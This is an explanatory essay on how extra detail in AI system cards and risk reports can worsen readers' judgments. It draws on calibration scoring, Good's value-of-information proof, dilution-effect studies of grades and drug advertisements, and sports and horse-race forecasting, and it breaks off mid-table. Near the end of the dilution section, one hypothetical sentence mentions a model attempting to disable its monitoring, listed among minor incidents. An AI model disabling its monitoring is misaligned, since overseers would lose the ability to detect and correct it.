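# When Extra Evidence in AI Risk Reports Worsens Decision Makers' Judgments

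## What it means for more information to make a judgment worse

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish reports on the dangers those models may pose, and regulators, auditors and journalists rely on them. Most of these reports open with a short verdict, followed by a lot of qualifying detail. Psychologists and decision theorists have studied for decades, mostly without AI in mind, whether people judge better when they take in more information. An ideal reasoner does under conditions that can be stated exactly, but real readers often fail to meet those conditions.

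An official at a national regulator might have ten minutes before a meeting to read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June of that year, and advise whether a new model needs more testing. In the card, Anthropic, an American AI developer, rates the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by its models (actions at odds with what people intended) as "very low". It raised that rating to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The card is 319 pages long by the count in the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which leaves the official less than two seconds a page. Even the reviewer, who reads these cards regularly, skips parts of them.

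A system card accompanies one model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report comes out periodically and covers all of a developer's models, with an argument for how large the overall risk is. Both draw on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

The words "very low" are the headline figure, meaning the score, grade or rating that a reader sees first and remembers. A qualifier is accurate information that changes how much the headline figure should count. For example, on page 16 of the June card, Anthropic adds that the risk is "higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", an earlier model. The two-page summary at the front omits that comparison, so an official who reads only the summary won't see it.

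### Scoring a judgment

Suppose the official makes a hundred judgments of this kind. Accuracy is the share that turn out right. Confidence is the probability the official gives that each one is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. A doctor who gets nine in ten diagnoses right but never states more than 50% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated.

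The usual way of scoring stated probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state probabilities they didn't believe. The Brier score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

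Say a forecaster announces 90% on a hundred occasions and the event happens on seventy of them. On those seventy the gap is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. On the other thirty it is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The average is 0.25. Had the forecaster announced 70% every time, the squared gaps would have been 0.09 and 0.49, and the average 0.21. In general, if someone always states the probability p and the event happens with frequency f, the score is

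f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

The first term is the price of not knowing which occasions are which. The second is the penalty for bad calibration, here 0.2 squared, or 0.04. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so its values are twice these.)

This sort of overconfidence is easy to find among professionals. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it had rained on only about half of the occasions when forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more. He also saw that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who always says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one occasion from another. A better-informed forecaster might sort the same hundred events into fifty that deserve 90% and fifty that deserve 50%, which is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.17. Good information should produce this kind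 of improvement.

### Why free information should not hurt

A 1967 proof by the British statistician I. J. Good shows that more information can never make an ideal reasoner's judgment worse. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good was answering a puzzle that A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on horses. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey rides it, and another given that fact plus many more. Ayer asked why we should prefer the second probability when each is correct relative to its evidence.

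Suppose a reasoner always picks the act with the highest expected payoff and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Good argued that such a reasoner never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing, and expects to do better if some result of the observation would change the choice.

In the official's case, suppose that approving a safe model is worth 1, approving an unsafe one is worth −3, and holding a model back for more tests is worth 0. The official thinks the model is 80% likely to be safe, so approval has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and is better than holding. Now an auditor's finding arrives, free to read, and the official believes that this auditor flags 75% of unsafe models and 12.5% of safe ones. There is a 25% chance of a flag, which would lower the probability that the model is safe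 to 40%. Approval would then be worth −1.4 on average, so the official would hold the model back, which is worth 0. If there is no flag, the probability that the model is safe rises to 93% and approval is worth about 0.73. Averaged over both cases, the expected value is 0.55, compared with 0.2 without the auditor.

The general proof works the same way. Without the finding, the 0.2 is the sum of 0.55 from the cases with no flag and −0.35 from the flagged ones. An uninformed official has to choose one act for both groups. An informed official chooses the best act for each, which replaces the −0.35 with 0. Choosing separately cannot give a lower total, because the official can still choose the same act for both. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that picks the best tax regime for each state, which by its own measure cannot do worse than it would with a single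 regime for the whole country.

Good thought the theorem covers a report that the decision maker already has. Torsell recounts that Good treated a person's existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation, worth making "provided that the cost is negligible".

That proviso is the first of several assumptions. "Free" means that looking takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. The reasoner must maximise expected payoff, update by Bayes' rule, and expect to keep doing both after looking. Looking must also not change the facts on which the payoff depends. This last condition can fail when two parties respond to each other, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that extra information can then lower expected payoff. For example, a developer may write an appendix differently if it knows a regulator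 will read it.

The proof also assumes that the reasoner knows exactly what the observation revealed, and Ahmed and Salow built a counterexample in which this fails. Imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand and sixty possible positions. If the hand points at 53, a glance shows only that it lies somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three positions are even, so the glance favours "even", which is wrong. A glance favours the wrong answer at every other position too. Suppose a viewer can pay 60 cents for a bet on "even" or "odd" that returns a dollar if it wins. The viewer will decline before looking, when each side has a 50% chance, but will always buy the losing side after looking. A second counterexample concerns people who dislike variation in their payoffs more than the standard theory allows. Both cases are contrived, and other philosophers dispute the account of evidence behind the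 first. Neither seems likely to explain why an official misreads a system card.

A more practical weakness is that the theorem concerns only the gain the reasoner expects, by the reasoner's own probabilities. Suppose the official believes the auditor's flags are informative, but the auditor actually flags a quarter of all models regardless of whether they are safe. The official still approves only the unflagged 75%, of which 80% are safe as before, and gains 0.15 on average, compared with 0.2 from ignoring the auditor. The official updated correctly at every step but did worse with the information because they had misjudged its strength. By Torsell's account, Hosiasson had already distinguished expected gains from actual ones. One of her arguments shows that more evidence brings larger actual gains if the bettor's probabilities match real frequencies. The other drops that condition and shows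 only that the bettor's expected gains are larger.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the first case to measure the value of information. Its benchmark is an ideal reasoner who knows the true frequencies. The value of information is the difference between that reasoner's expected performance with it and without it, and nobody given the same information can do better on average than the benchmark. This value is never negative when the information is free and the assumptions hold. So when an experiment finds that people did worse with additional accurate information, the loss must come from how they combined, weighed or attended to it, or from the time it took them to use it. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos's 1989 list of such failings, which includes taking a signal at face value, forgetting, wishful thinking and clinging to earlier beliefs.

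A reader who runs short of time may not have made a mistake. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models an agent that loses utility for each piece of evidence it processes and stops as soon as it has enough to decide. The value of information can also depend on how much work it saves. The first twenty digits of a safe's combination greatly shorten the search for the rest, though the standard calculation gives them no value because they reveal nothing about what is inside. Conversely, a qualifier that takes an hour of arithmetic to apply is worth very little to someone with ten minutes.

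### How it goes wrong

Four failures explain most cases in which more information worsens real readers' judgments. Readers may average evidence that they should add, so that a weak warning beside a strong one leaves them less alarmed than the strong one alone would have. They may become more confident without becoming more accurate. They may understand a qualifier but fail to apply it to the headline figure, for example by treating a clean result as proof of safety even though they know the test misses half of all dangerous models. Or they may run out of attention for the important parts of a report because they used it on less important ones.

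Experimenters detect these failures by comparing judgments made with more and with less information. With more information, a judgment can become less extreme, less accurate or worse calibrated. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but none implies the others.

Suppose the official was 90% sure that a certain kind of model was safe and, after reading the appendix, is 70% sure. If 70% of such models prove safe, the appendix improved the official's judgment, and the Brier score over many cases falls from 0.25 to 0.21. If 90% prove safe, the appendix made the judgment worse, and the score rises from 0.09 to 0.13. The official's confidence drops by the same amount in both cases, so a reader who becomes less sure of a confident headline figure may have been confused by detail or may have learned that the figure deserved less trust.

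More information can also improve accuracy while worsening calibration. Suppose an official with only the summary gets 60% of these judgments right and claims 60% confidence, but with the full document gets 65% right and claims 85% confidence. The official's confidence now exceeds their accuracy by 20 percentage points, and their Brier score has worsened from 0.24 to about 0.27. Whether that counts as harm depends on how the confidence is used. If the official only ever chooses between approving and holding, the full document helps, because five more judgments in a hundred are right. If high confidence also leads the official to cancel a second test, the gain may disappear, because the cases that most needed that test include some the official felt sure about.

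It is hard to score a real risk rating in any of these ways. "Very low" has no number attached, and the catastrophes in question are hopefully too rare to estimate a frequency from. This is one reason the useful experiments use other tasks, such as predicting the result of a game, where the true answer is eventually known. An experiment that finds only that extra detail made people's estimates more moderate has not shown harm, because that also requires the true answers, or at least an agreed calculation of what the evidence supported.

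## Predicting grades and judging drug risks from lists of mixed evidence

Much of the research on whether extra facts weaken a judgment goes back to experiments in which people guessed a student's grades. In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grade point average (GPA), which in the US has a maximum of 4.0. Participants drew strong conclusions from the hours alone. When they also learned facts that other people had judged completely irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, they moved their predictions towards the middle, sometimes by a lot.

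The study hours are diagnostic evidence, which is evidence that is more or less likely if a claim is true than if it is false. The plants are non-diagnostic, because good and bad students are equally likely to keep them. When adding irrelevant or weak evidence weakens a judgment, psychologists call it the dilution effect.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, ran a version of the task with 160 undergraduates. Their student, Robert, also studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read that his friends considered him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he described himself as cheerful and that he had never dated one person for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each of these details useless for predicting grades. Tetlock and Boettger told everyone to predict 3.0, roughly the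 average at their university, if they had nothing useful to go on.

Participants who knew only the study hours placed Robert 0.58 grade points from the average. Those who also read the irrelevant facts placed him 0.32 points from it, so those facts removed nearly half the influence of the study hours. The same thing happened when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient named David was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as the average. Their ratings were 2.35 points from the average without irrelevant facts, and 1.45 points from it when they also read that David had an IQ of 110 and had hurt his back skiing.

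Robert has no real grades, so nobody can say which of these predictions was better. But an uninformative fact shouldn't change a prediction, so at least one of the two averages must be wrong. Researchers usually considered the diluted one the mistake.

### Adding and averaging

An ideal reasoner combines evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose studying three hours a week is eight times as common among students with poor grades as among the rest, which gives it a ratio of 8. Keeping plants is equally common in both groups, so it has a ratio of 1 and leaves the total at 8. If the student also finds his courses boring, and that is twice as common among students with poor grades, the combined ratio is 16, provided that the two facts are independent within each group. Weak evidence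 that points the same way should therefore strengthen the conclusion a little.

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. In base 2, the logarithms are 3 for the study hours, 1 for the boredom and 0 for the plants. Someone who adds the logarithms for the hours and the boredom gets 4, or a ratio of 16, while someone who averages them gets 2, or a ratio of 4. With averaging, the boredom therefore halves the ratio from 8 to 4, when it should have doubled it.

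Lists of dangers raise the same problem. If a drug has two side effects, each rated 9 out of 10 for severity, the ratings total 18 and average 9. Adding a third side effect rated 2 raises the total to 20 but lowers the average to 6.7. Someone who adds the ratings will therefore judge the longer list slightly worse, while someone who averages them will judge it much milder. Severity ratings don't really come in units that can be added, and the probability of each side effect matters too, but it is hard to see how a mild side effect could make the severe ones less bad.

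Someone who averages the items may also give some more weight than others. If each serious side effect counts five times as much as the minor one, the average falls only to 8.4, and it would fall even less if the minor one had less weight.

Averaging would therefore dilute a judgment even when every fact is relevant. This matters more for AI risk reports than the original grade experiments do, because a system card is unlikely to include irrelevant details such as someone's plants, but it may well include minor findings about the same risk as the major ones.

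### Side effects in drug advertisements

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested this in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* with 3,059 participants in the United States, the only country besides New Zealand with this kind of advertising. In each of six experiments, some people learned about a drug's serious and minor side effects and others learned only about the serious ones. Both groups then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7.

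In the largest experiment, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds. The other half heard a version from which the experimenters had cut three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe, 5.43 against 5.62. The other main experiments used printed material, and the results all went the same way:

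| Drug and format | People compared | Severity, full list | Severity, serious only | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta (depression), audio advertisement | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta (sleep), print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify (depression), one-page drug facts box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta (attention disorder), advertisement text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
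| Xylopinol (invented sleeping drug), short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Pooled over these experiments and a sixth in the paper's supplement, d was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37), which is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the shorter list would give the higher rating about 58% of the time.

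In four of the experiments, Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, and people with the full list gave lower ratings there too. For Abilify the averages were 5.23 with the full list and 5.60 without it. Averaging would be the right way to answer "how serious are the side effects?" if the question is about the typical side effect, but minor side effects cannot reduce the overall risk.

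Listeners to the full Cymbalta advertisement recalled more of the serious side effects than listeners to the shorter version (3.18 on average, against 2.78), so inattention doesn't explain the result either. Among those who heard the shorter version, people who recalled more serious side effects rated the drug as more dangerous, but recall made almost no difference to the ratings of those who heard the full version.

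The evidence on the drug's appeal is weaker. Sivanathan and Kakkar asked how likely people would be to buy the drug, how well they thought it would work and how it should be priced against its competitors. They conclude that the full list made drugs more attractive, but they found no direct difference in appeal between the groups. They instead rely on an indirect effect, in which the full list lowered judged severity and people who judged the side effects milder tended to like the drug more. Because the experiment randomized only the lists, the link between severity and appeal could also arise if people who like a drug for other reasons play down its side effects. Sivanathan and Kakkar reply that an opposing effect can hide a direct one. That is possible, but it leaves no good evidence that the full list would make more people ask for the drug.

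To test a remedy, a third group in the invented-drug experiment read the full list with the serious side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. This group's average was 5.84, almost the same as the 5.85 for people who saw only the serious side effects. Averaging predicts this result if the red type leads readers to give the minor items very little weight. But red type may be alarming in itself, and no group saw the serious side effects alone in red, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

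Sivanathan and Kakkar blamed rules from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which they said require advertisements to list the most frequent side effects alongside the severe ones. In *More risks can feel less risky*, a commentary on the experiments, Zikmund-Fisher (2017) likewise wrote that advertisements must disclose each specific risk. These descriptions fit print better than television. According to *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, a print advertisement must include a "brief summary" that generally covers every risk in the drug's approved labelling. A television or radio advertisement must state only the major risks, as long as it makes "adequate provision" for people to find the rest. In guidance drafted in 1997 and finalised in 1999, the FDA accepted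 websites, toll-free numbers, print advertisements and doctors as ways to do this. If the law firm is right, the makers of Cymbalta did not have to mention dry mouth on air, although they did.

The same framework still applies. Citeline's *Rx Drug TV Ads Must Present ‘Major Statement’ Simultaneously* describes a further FDA rule, which requires a clear, conspicuous and neutral statement of the major risks. Television advertisements must present it in sound and on screen at once. A much bigger change may follow, because the US health department, HHS, announced plans in September 2025 to abolish the adequate-provision option, which it called a loophole for withholding vital safety information. Broadcasters would then have to include the whole brief summary, which runs to several pages for many drugs. Latham & Watkins expected the formal proposal in December 2026. In November, Zywicki (2026)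 described the plan as still in its early stages in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, an opinion piece opposing it.

Critics expect the cost to drive drug advertisements off the air. Zywicki adds that medical jargon would confuse viewers, and Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts*, reports a similar worry from specialists. Dilution is a separate problem, because viewers could understand and remember every item on a longer list and still be less worried, as the Cymbalta listeners were. But the experiments don't show what several pages of risks would do. In the lists that Sivanathan and Kakkar give in full, they added only two or three minor side effects to a handful of serious ones.

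### Resemblance and relevance

Nisbett and his colleagues thought their participants were predicting by resemblance rather than averaging, comparing the student with their picture of someone who gets poor grades. Three hours of study a week fits that picture, but plants and tennis are not part of it, so each such detail makes the student resemble it less.

Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argued from two experiments that the original irrelevant facts caused dilution because they fit the stereotype badly. Equally useless facts that are typical of the category can leave the judgment unchanged or make it more extreme. Simple averaging cannot explain this, because a useless fact would always pull the average towards the middle. If resemblance is the right explanation, harmless details in an AI report could push a reader either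 way. A quirk that reminds the reader of a film about a rogue machine might raise the perceived danger, while a dull detail about the same test might lower it.

Another explanation is that participants apply the rules of ordinary conversation. People rarely mention irrelevant things, so a listener reasonably assumes that whatever someone mentions matters. A participant who hears that Robert has never dated anyone for longer than two months may think the experimenter had a reason for saying so. Tetlock and Boettger had already raised this possibility in 1989, and they doubted that the effect would count as an error if this explanation were true.

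Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested the idea with descriptions of a product. Irrelevant information diluted the effect of good and bad facts about the product, but not when the experimenters had warned participants that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support at best. His own experiment with 224 people found no support, and his meta-analysis of the available studies gave a similar result. In his experiment, dilution occurred only among people with a strong personal need for structure. Tetlock and Boettger's results are also hard to explain with the conversational account, because they found dilution even though they had told all their participants that they might not find the information useful.

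Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep participants from treating the evidence as something the experimenter was telling them. Participants acted as jurors in a simplified version of a real Paris court case about a man accused of an assault that led to the victim's death. They estimated the probability that he was guilty before and after reading further statements. The diagnostic statement was that he had threatened the victim several times, and the irrelevant one was that he walked with long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes. When the statements came from no particular source, the diagnostic statement alone raised the average estimate from 61% to 70%, while both statements together raised it from 64% to 69%. When witnesses gave the statements, the diagnostic statement alone raised the average from 59% to 66%, while both together lowered it slightly,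 from 63% to 61%.

This is some evidence against the conversational account, but a juror may also assume that a court hears only what matters. Madsen and colleagues also found that people expected the irrelevant statement to weaken a jury's belief in guilt when an unreliable witness gave it, but not when a reliable one did. But the witnesses swapped roles in that experiment, so when the reliable witness talked about clothes, the unreliable one reported the threats. The unreliable witness's report had lowered the estimate of guilt, so there was no increase for the statement about clothes to dilute.

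The conversational account probably fits official reports better than it fits psychology experiments. A developer chooses what goes into a system card, so a regulator who reads several pages about one test will reasonably assume that the test bears on the verdict. That assumption fails if the developer included the test for completeness, or because the previous card had a similar one. On this view, a reader could reason well and still reach a worse judgment.

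### Having to justify a judgment

Officials usually have to explain their advice, which seems likely to make them more careful. Tetlock and Boettger cite several earlier experiments in which it did. For example, people who expected to justify their views were less attached to first impressions and less overconfident. But in the grade task, Tetlock and Boettger found that expecting to justify predictions could also make them worse.

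Half of their participants expected complete confidentiality. The others knew that researchers would interview them about their impressions and record the conversation. Among these accountable participants, the irrelevant facts cut the predicted distance from the average GPA from 0.62 points to 0.11, while among the rest it fell from 0.58 to 0.32. In the child-abuse task, the distance fell from 2.55 points to 0.45, so four irrelevant facts removed most of the effect of evidence about violent fantasies and heavy drinking, or about volunteer work at a school.

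Accountable people paid more attention to all the information, including irrelevant facts, rather than simply playing safe. When they knew only the study hours, their predictions were about as extreme as everyone else's. When they were also told that a hard-working Robert enjoyed intellectual activities, or that a lazy one found his courses boring, their predictions were more extreme than those of the anonymous participants (0.78 against 0.67). When the extra facts contradicted the study hours, their predictions were closer to the average (0.08 against 0.18).

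The notes participants wrote before predicting show how irrelevant facts influenced them. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sport has a lot of energy and should do well. Accountable participants wrote more complex notes, and among people who had read irrelevant facts, those who wrote more complex notes made more moderate predictions.

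An official who must defend a recommendation to a minister is in a somewhat similar position, and a long appendix gives that official plenty to interpret. But the accountable students also used relevant evidence more fully than the others did, so the same pressure could help if most of the appendix is relevant. The experiment was small, with ten people in each condition (twenty after pooling the 3-hour and 31-hour versions), and the effect that accountability strengthened has since failed to appear in the same kind of task.

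### The failed replication

In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade experiment with 796 people and preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting data. Participants saw evidence of a high or a low GPA, either alone or with irrelevant facts, such as that the student called himself cheerful. They also varied the materials so that the result would not depend on one set of facts. The researchers found no dilution and concluded that the effect is less robust than earlier researchers had claimed.

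Chance is an unlikely explanation for Highhouse and colleagues' failure to find dilution. Among Tetlock and Boettger's anonymous participants, the dilution of grade predictions was about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly four times the effect in the drug experiments. If Highhouse and colleagues split their sample evenly, they would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the drug experiments. Their result is evidence against the claim that irrelevant facts reliably weaken predictions about a person's performance. However, they did not directly test weak but relevant evidence, and their participants were not expecting an interview.

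Dilution, where it does occur, may also not be a mistake. In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with simple perceptual material for which they could calculate the right answers. An earlier abstract, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* (2015), had described the approach, with participants estimating likelihood ratios directly. As usual, people judged diagnostic evidence as stronger on its own than in combination with non-diagnostic evidence. But their judgments of the combination were fairly accurate, and they had overestimated the diagnostic evidence when they saw it alone.

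Their best explanation was that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way. In the grade task, someone who knows only that Robert studies three hours a week would imagine that he also misses lectures and hands in essays late. The irrelevant facts would replace some of this imagined evidence with something neutral, making the prediction more moderate and, if this explanation is right, more accurate.

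It isn't clear that this carries over from perceptual tasks to verbal ones, but it does weaken the usual reading of the drug experiments. A drug cannot become safer because a list mentions its minor side effects, so at least one group misjudged it, but Sivanathan and Kakkar had no correct severity rating to check either group's answers against. Perhaps people who read only about liver damage and suicidal thoughts overestimated the drug's risks. A regulator who reads only an alarming summary could make the same mistake.

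In *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025), 2,535 participants across four studies judged the moral character of people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant details also diluted these judgments, making them less extreme in both directions, though the effect was more robust for people who had behaved badly. McHugh and Igou ruled out the explanation that the details make a wrongdoer seem more human. They had based their prediction on resemblance, although Igou had earlier argued for the conversational account.

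The failed replication contradicts the general law that any irrelevant fact weakens any prediction, but larger samples support a narrower version. People tend to rate something as less bad when its description mixes serious points with trivial or irrelevant ones, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the drug experiments. Other researchers have also found that weak but relevant items, the kind a risk report is most likely to contain, can dilute strong ones. In AI reporting, the closest parallel would be a list of incidents in which a model's attempt to disable its monitoring appears among a dozen minor lapses. But participants in the drug experiments rated unfamiliar products online within a few minutes, with nothing at stake, and a regulator who knows which incidents are serious might give the minor ones almost no weight.

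## Predicting basketball games and horse races from growing amounts of data

The winner of a basketball game is soon known, unlike the severity of a drug's side effects, so an experimenter can measure how accuracy and confidence each change as people learn more.

### Team names in basketball

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict games from an NBA season. In all four experiments, everyone saw each team's win record and the halftime score, and half of the participants also saw the teams' names.

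Knowing the teams' names made basketball fans' predictions less accurate because they relied less on the statistics. This was partly because they tended to bet on the more familiar team even when the statistics favoured its opponent. Fans who knew the names were nevertheless more confident and believed the names improved their predictions. In the final experiment fans placed real bets, and those who knew the names earned less money but still thought the names had helped.

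Names changed people's answers, whereas dilution usually just makes them milder. An extra fact can make a pick less accurate only by switching it. Suppose the team with the better statistics wins 75% of the time, so a fan who always picks it gets 75 games in 100 right. If the names lead the fan to pick the other team in ten ordinary games, the fan gets 2.5 of those right instead of 7.5, and 70 in total. But if the fan overrules the statistics only in close games, where the favourite wins 55% of the time, ten switches lose only one correct pick. Names therefore reduce accuracy substantially only if they mislead fans often, or in games that aren't close.

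A team's name can be useful because it may remind a fan that the star player is injured or that the team has had an easy run of opponents, neither of which shows up in the win record. An ideal reasoner would use this knowledge and do at least as well on average as without it. But the win record and halftime score already reflect most of what makes a team good, so the name may add little. It also reminds fans of things that barely help predict the game, such as a championship ten years ago.

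Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This could explain Hall's result, although they did not study team names. Suppose two teams start out level, the statistics favour team A with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the names favour team B with a ratio of 1.2. The correct odds are 3 divided by 1.2, or 2.5 to 1 on A. A fan who treats the statistics as a ratio of 1.8 and the names as a ratio of 2 gets odds of 0.9 to 1 and picks B. Either mistake alone would have left A ahead at 1.5 to 1.

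People can also make their own predictions worse without learning anything new. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants, in which people who first predicted details of a game were then worse at predicting the winner of some games. Kelly ruled out fatigue, inattention and thinking too hard as causes. The most likely explanation was that predicting the details brought to mind information that was less useful, and people gave it weight at the expense of better information. Kwanho Suk and colleagues at Korea University Business School found a similar effect in real and experimental sports betting. People who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting a win, loss or tie than people who bet on the overall result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed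 Information May Be Better*.

An official who rates a dozen separate test results before judging the overall risk from an AI model works in a similar order. The comparison is loose, because test results should bear on overall risk much more than most details of a game bear on who wins it.

### Horse races, football and a clinical case

Hall and colleagues' result is often cited alongside several earlier and later experiments that found something different. In those experiments, accuracy stayed roughly level as people got more information, while confidence kept rising. People's calibration got worse, but reading less would not have made them more accurate on average.

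The most quoted figures come from the psychologist Paul Slovic's study of eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races from records of past performance. From a list of 88 variables, each chose the 5 they would most want to have, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. They then predicted past races, after the researchers had removed anything that identified the horses, and revised their predictions as they received more of their chosen variables. According to *Additional information*, a chapter on Jason Collins's blog, the handicappers picked 17% of the winners with 5 variables and expected to pick 19%. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked 10%. With 10 variables they still picked 17% but expected 24%, and with 40 they picked 17% but expected more than 30%.

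If they had stated the same confidence for every race at a given number of variables, their Brier score would have risen from about 0.142 with 5 variables to at least 0.158 with 40. All of that increase would have come from worse calibration.

Slovic presented these results in a talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), at a meeting on quantitative research in finance. He said that he and his colleagues were still conducting the study, so this well-known finding about information and confidence rests on unfinished work with eight people. Slovic gives no percentages in the passage reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a post on the website Daily Speculations, and refers his audience to a chart in a handout. The percentages in later accounts, including Why We Make Mistakes' *Information Overload* (2009), probably come from that chart.

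Slovic called the flat average "somewhat misleading". With more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. Someone who picks 17% of the winners in 40 races gets about seven right, so one or two lucky finishes could move a person from one group to another. Confidence, by contrast, rose in all eight handicappers.

The handicappers had also chosen their best five variables first, and perhaps the other 35 had little to add. If so, an ideal reasoner would also have gained little accuracy, but would not have become much more confident. When the handicappers judged the same races twice, Slovic found that they were inconsistent when they had 5 variables and more inconsistent when they had 40, whether he counted changes to the predicted winner or changes anywhere in the top five. This inconsistency may have cancelled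 out any benefit from the extra variables.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more relevant information. In one study, people who knew college football well predicted the results of games without knowing which schools were playing, so loyalty to a familiar team can't explain the extra confidence (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for how little of the additional information they can use. On this view, someone who receives forty statistics but can combine only six feels nearly as sure as if they had used all forty.

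In an earlier study, reported in 1965, Stuart Oskamp had clinicians assess one patient's case in stages, with more detail at each stage. According to *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), the clinicians' confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

### Stock prices and medical symptoms

More recent experiments have asked whether people notice when additional information is not helping them, and whether overconfidence makes them stop looking for more.

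In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) ran a competition in which 196 business undergraduates forecast the prices of three stocks three months ahead. For one stock, the students saw only a price chart and past returns. For another, they also saw accounting figures such as book value and operating profit. For the third, they saw all of that plus the number of employees, the location of the headquarters and general statements, such as "prices can depend on demand in the stock market". The three most accurate students for each stock in each group won €20, €15 and €10.

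Students who had more information felt that they had more of what they needed to make an accurate forecast, but the extra information did not change their price estimates or make them more accurate. Oehler and colleagues call it "placebic" because it makes people feel better informed. They found the same effect regardless of the students' financial knowledge or general overconfidence.

However, the students did not become more sure of winning. When they had more information, those who were less overconfident to begin with lowered their expectations of a prize, bringing them closer to their real chances, but the more overconfident students did not. People can therefore feel well informed without expecting to be right. It isn't surprising that accuracy did not improve, because three-month stock prices are very hard to predict from any public information. A system card contains some general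 statements like those the students read, but a regulator would expect most of its test results to be more useful than the location of a company's headquarters.

Hong and colleagues gave 86 undergraduates at a US women's college descriptions of patients with common illnesses. At each of three stages the students saw another symptom or group of symptoms, chose one of four possible diagnoses and stated their confidence in it. One group had no medical reading beforehand. A second group studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes and then had to give it back. The third group could consult a sheet throughout. (Hong and colleagues describe this group's material in one place as a longer worksheet and in another as the same sheet, so the experiment tests having a reference to hand as much as it tests reading more.)

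In the second experiment, the same students diagnosed new patients but could decide after each of the first two stages whether to see more symptoms. Overconfidence in this table is average confidence minus average accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three stages:

| Reading | Overconfidence, experiment 1 | Overconfidence, experiment 2 | Asked for more after first diagnosis | Asked for more after second diagnosis |
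|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 19 | 60% | 45% |
| Five minutes | 33 | 31 | 42% | 33% |
| Sheet available throughout | 6 | 12 | 60% | 61% |

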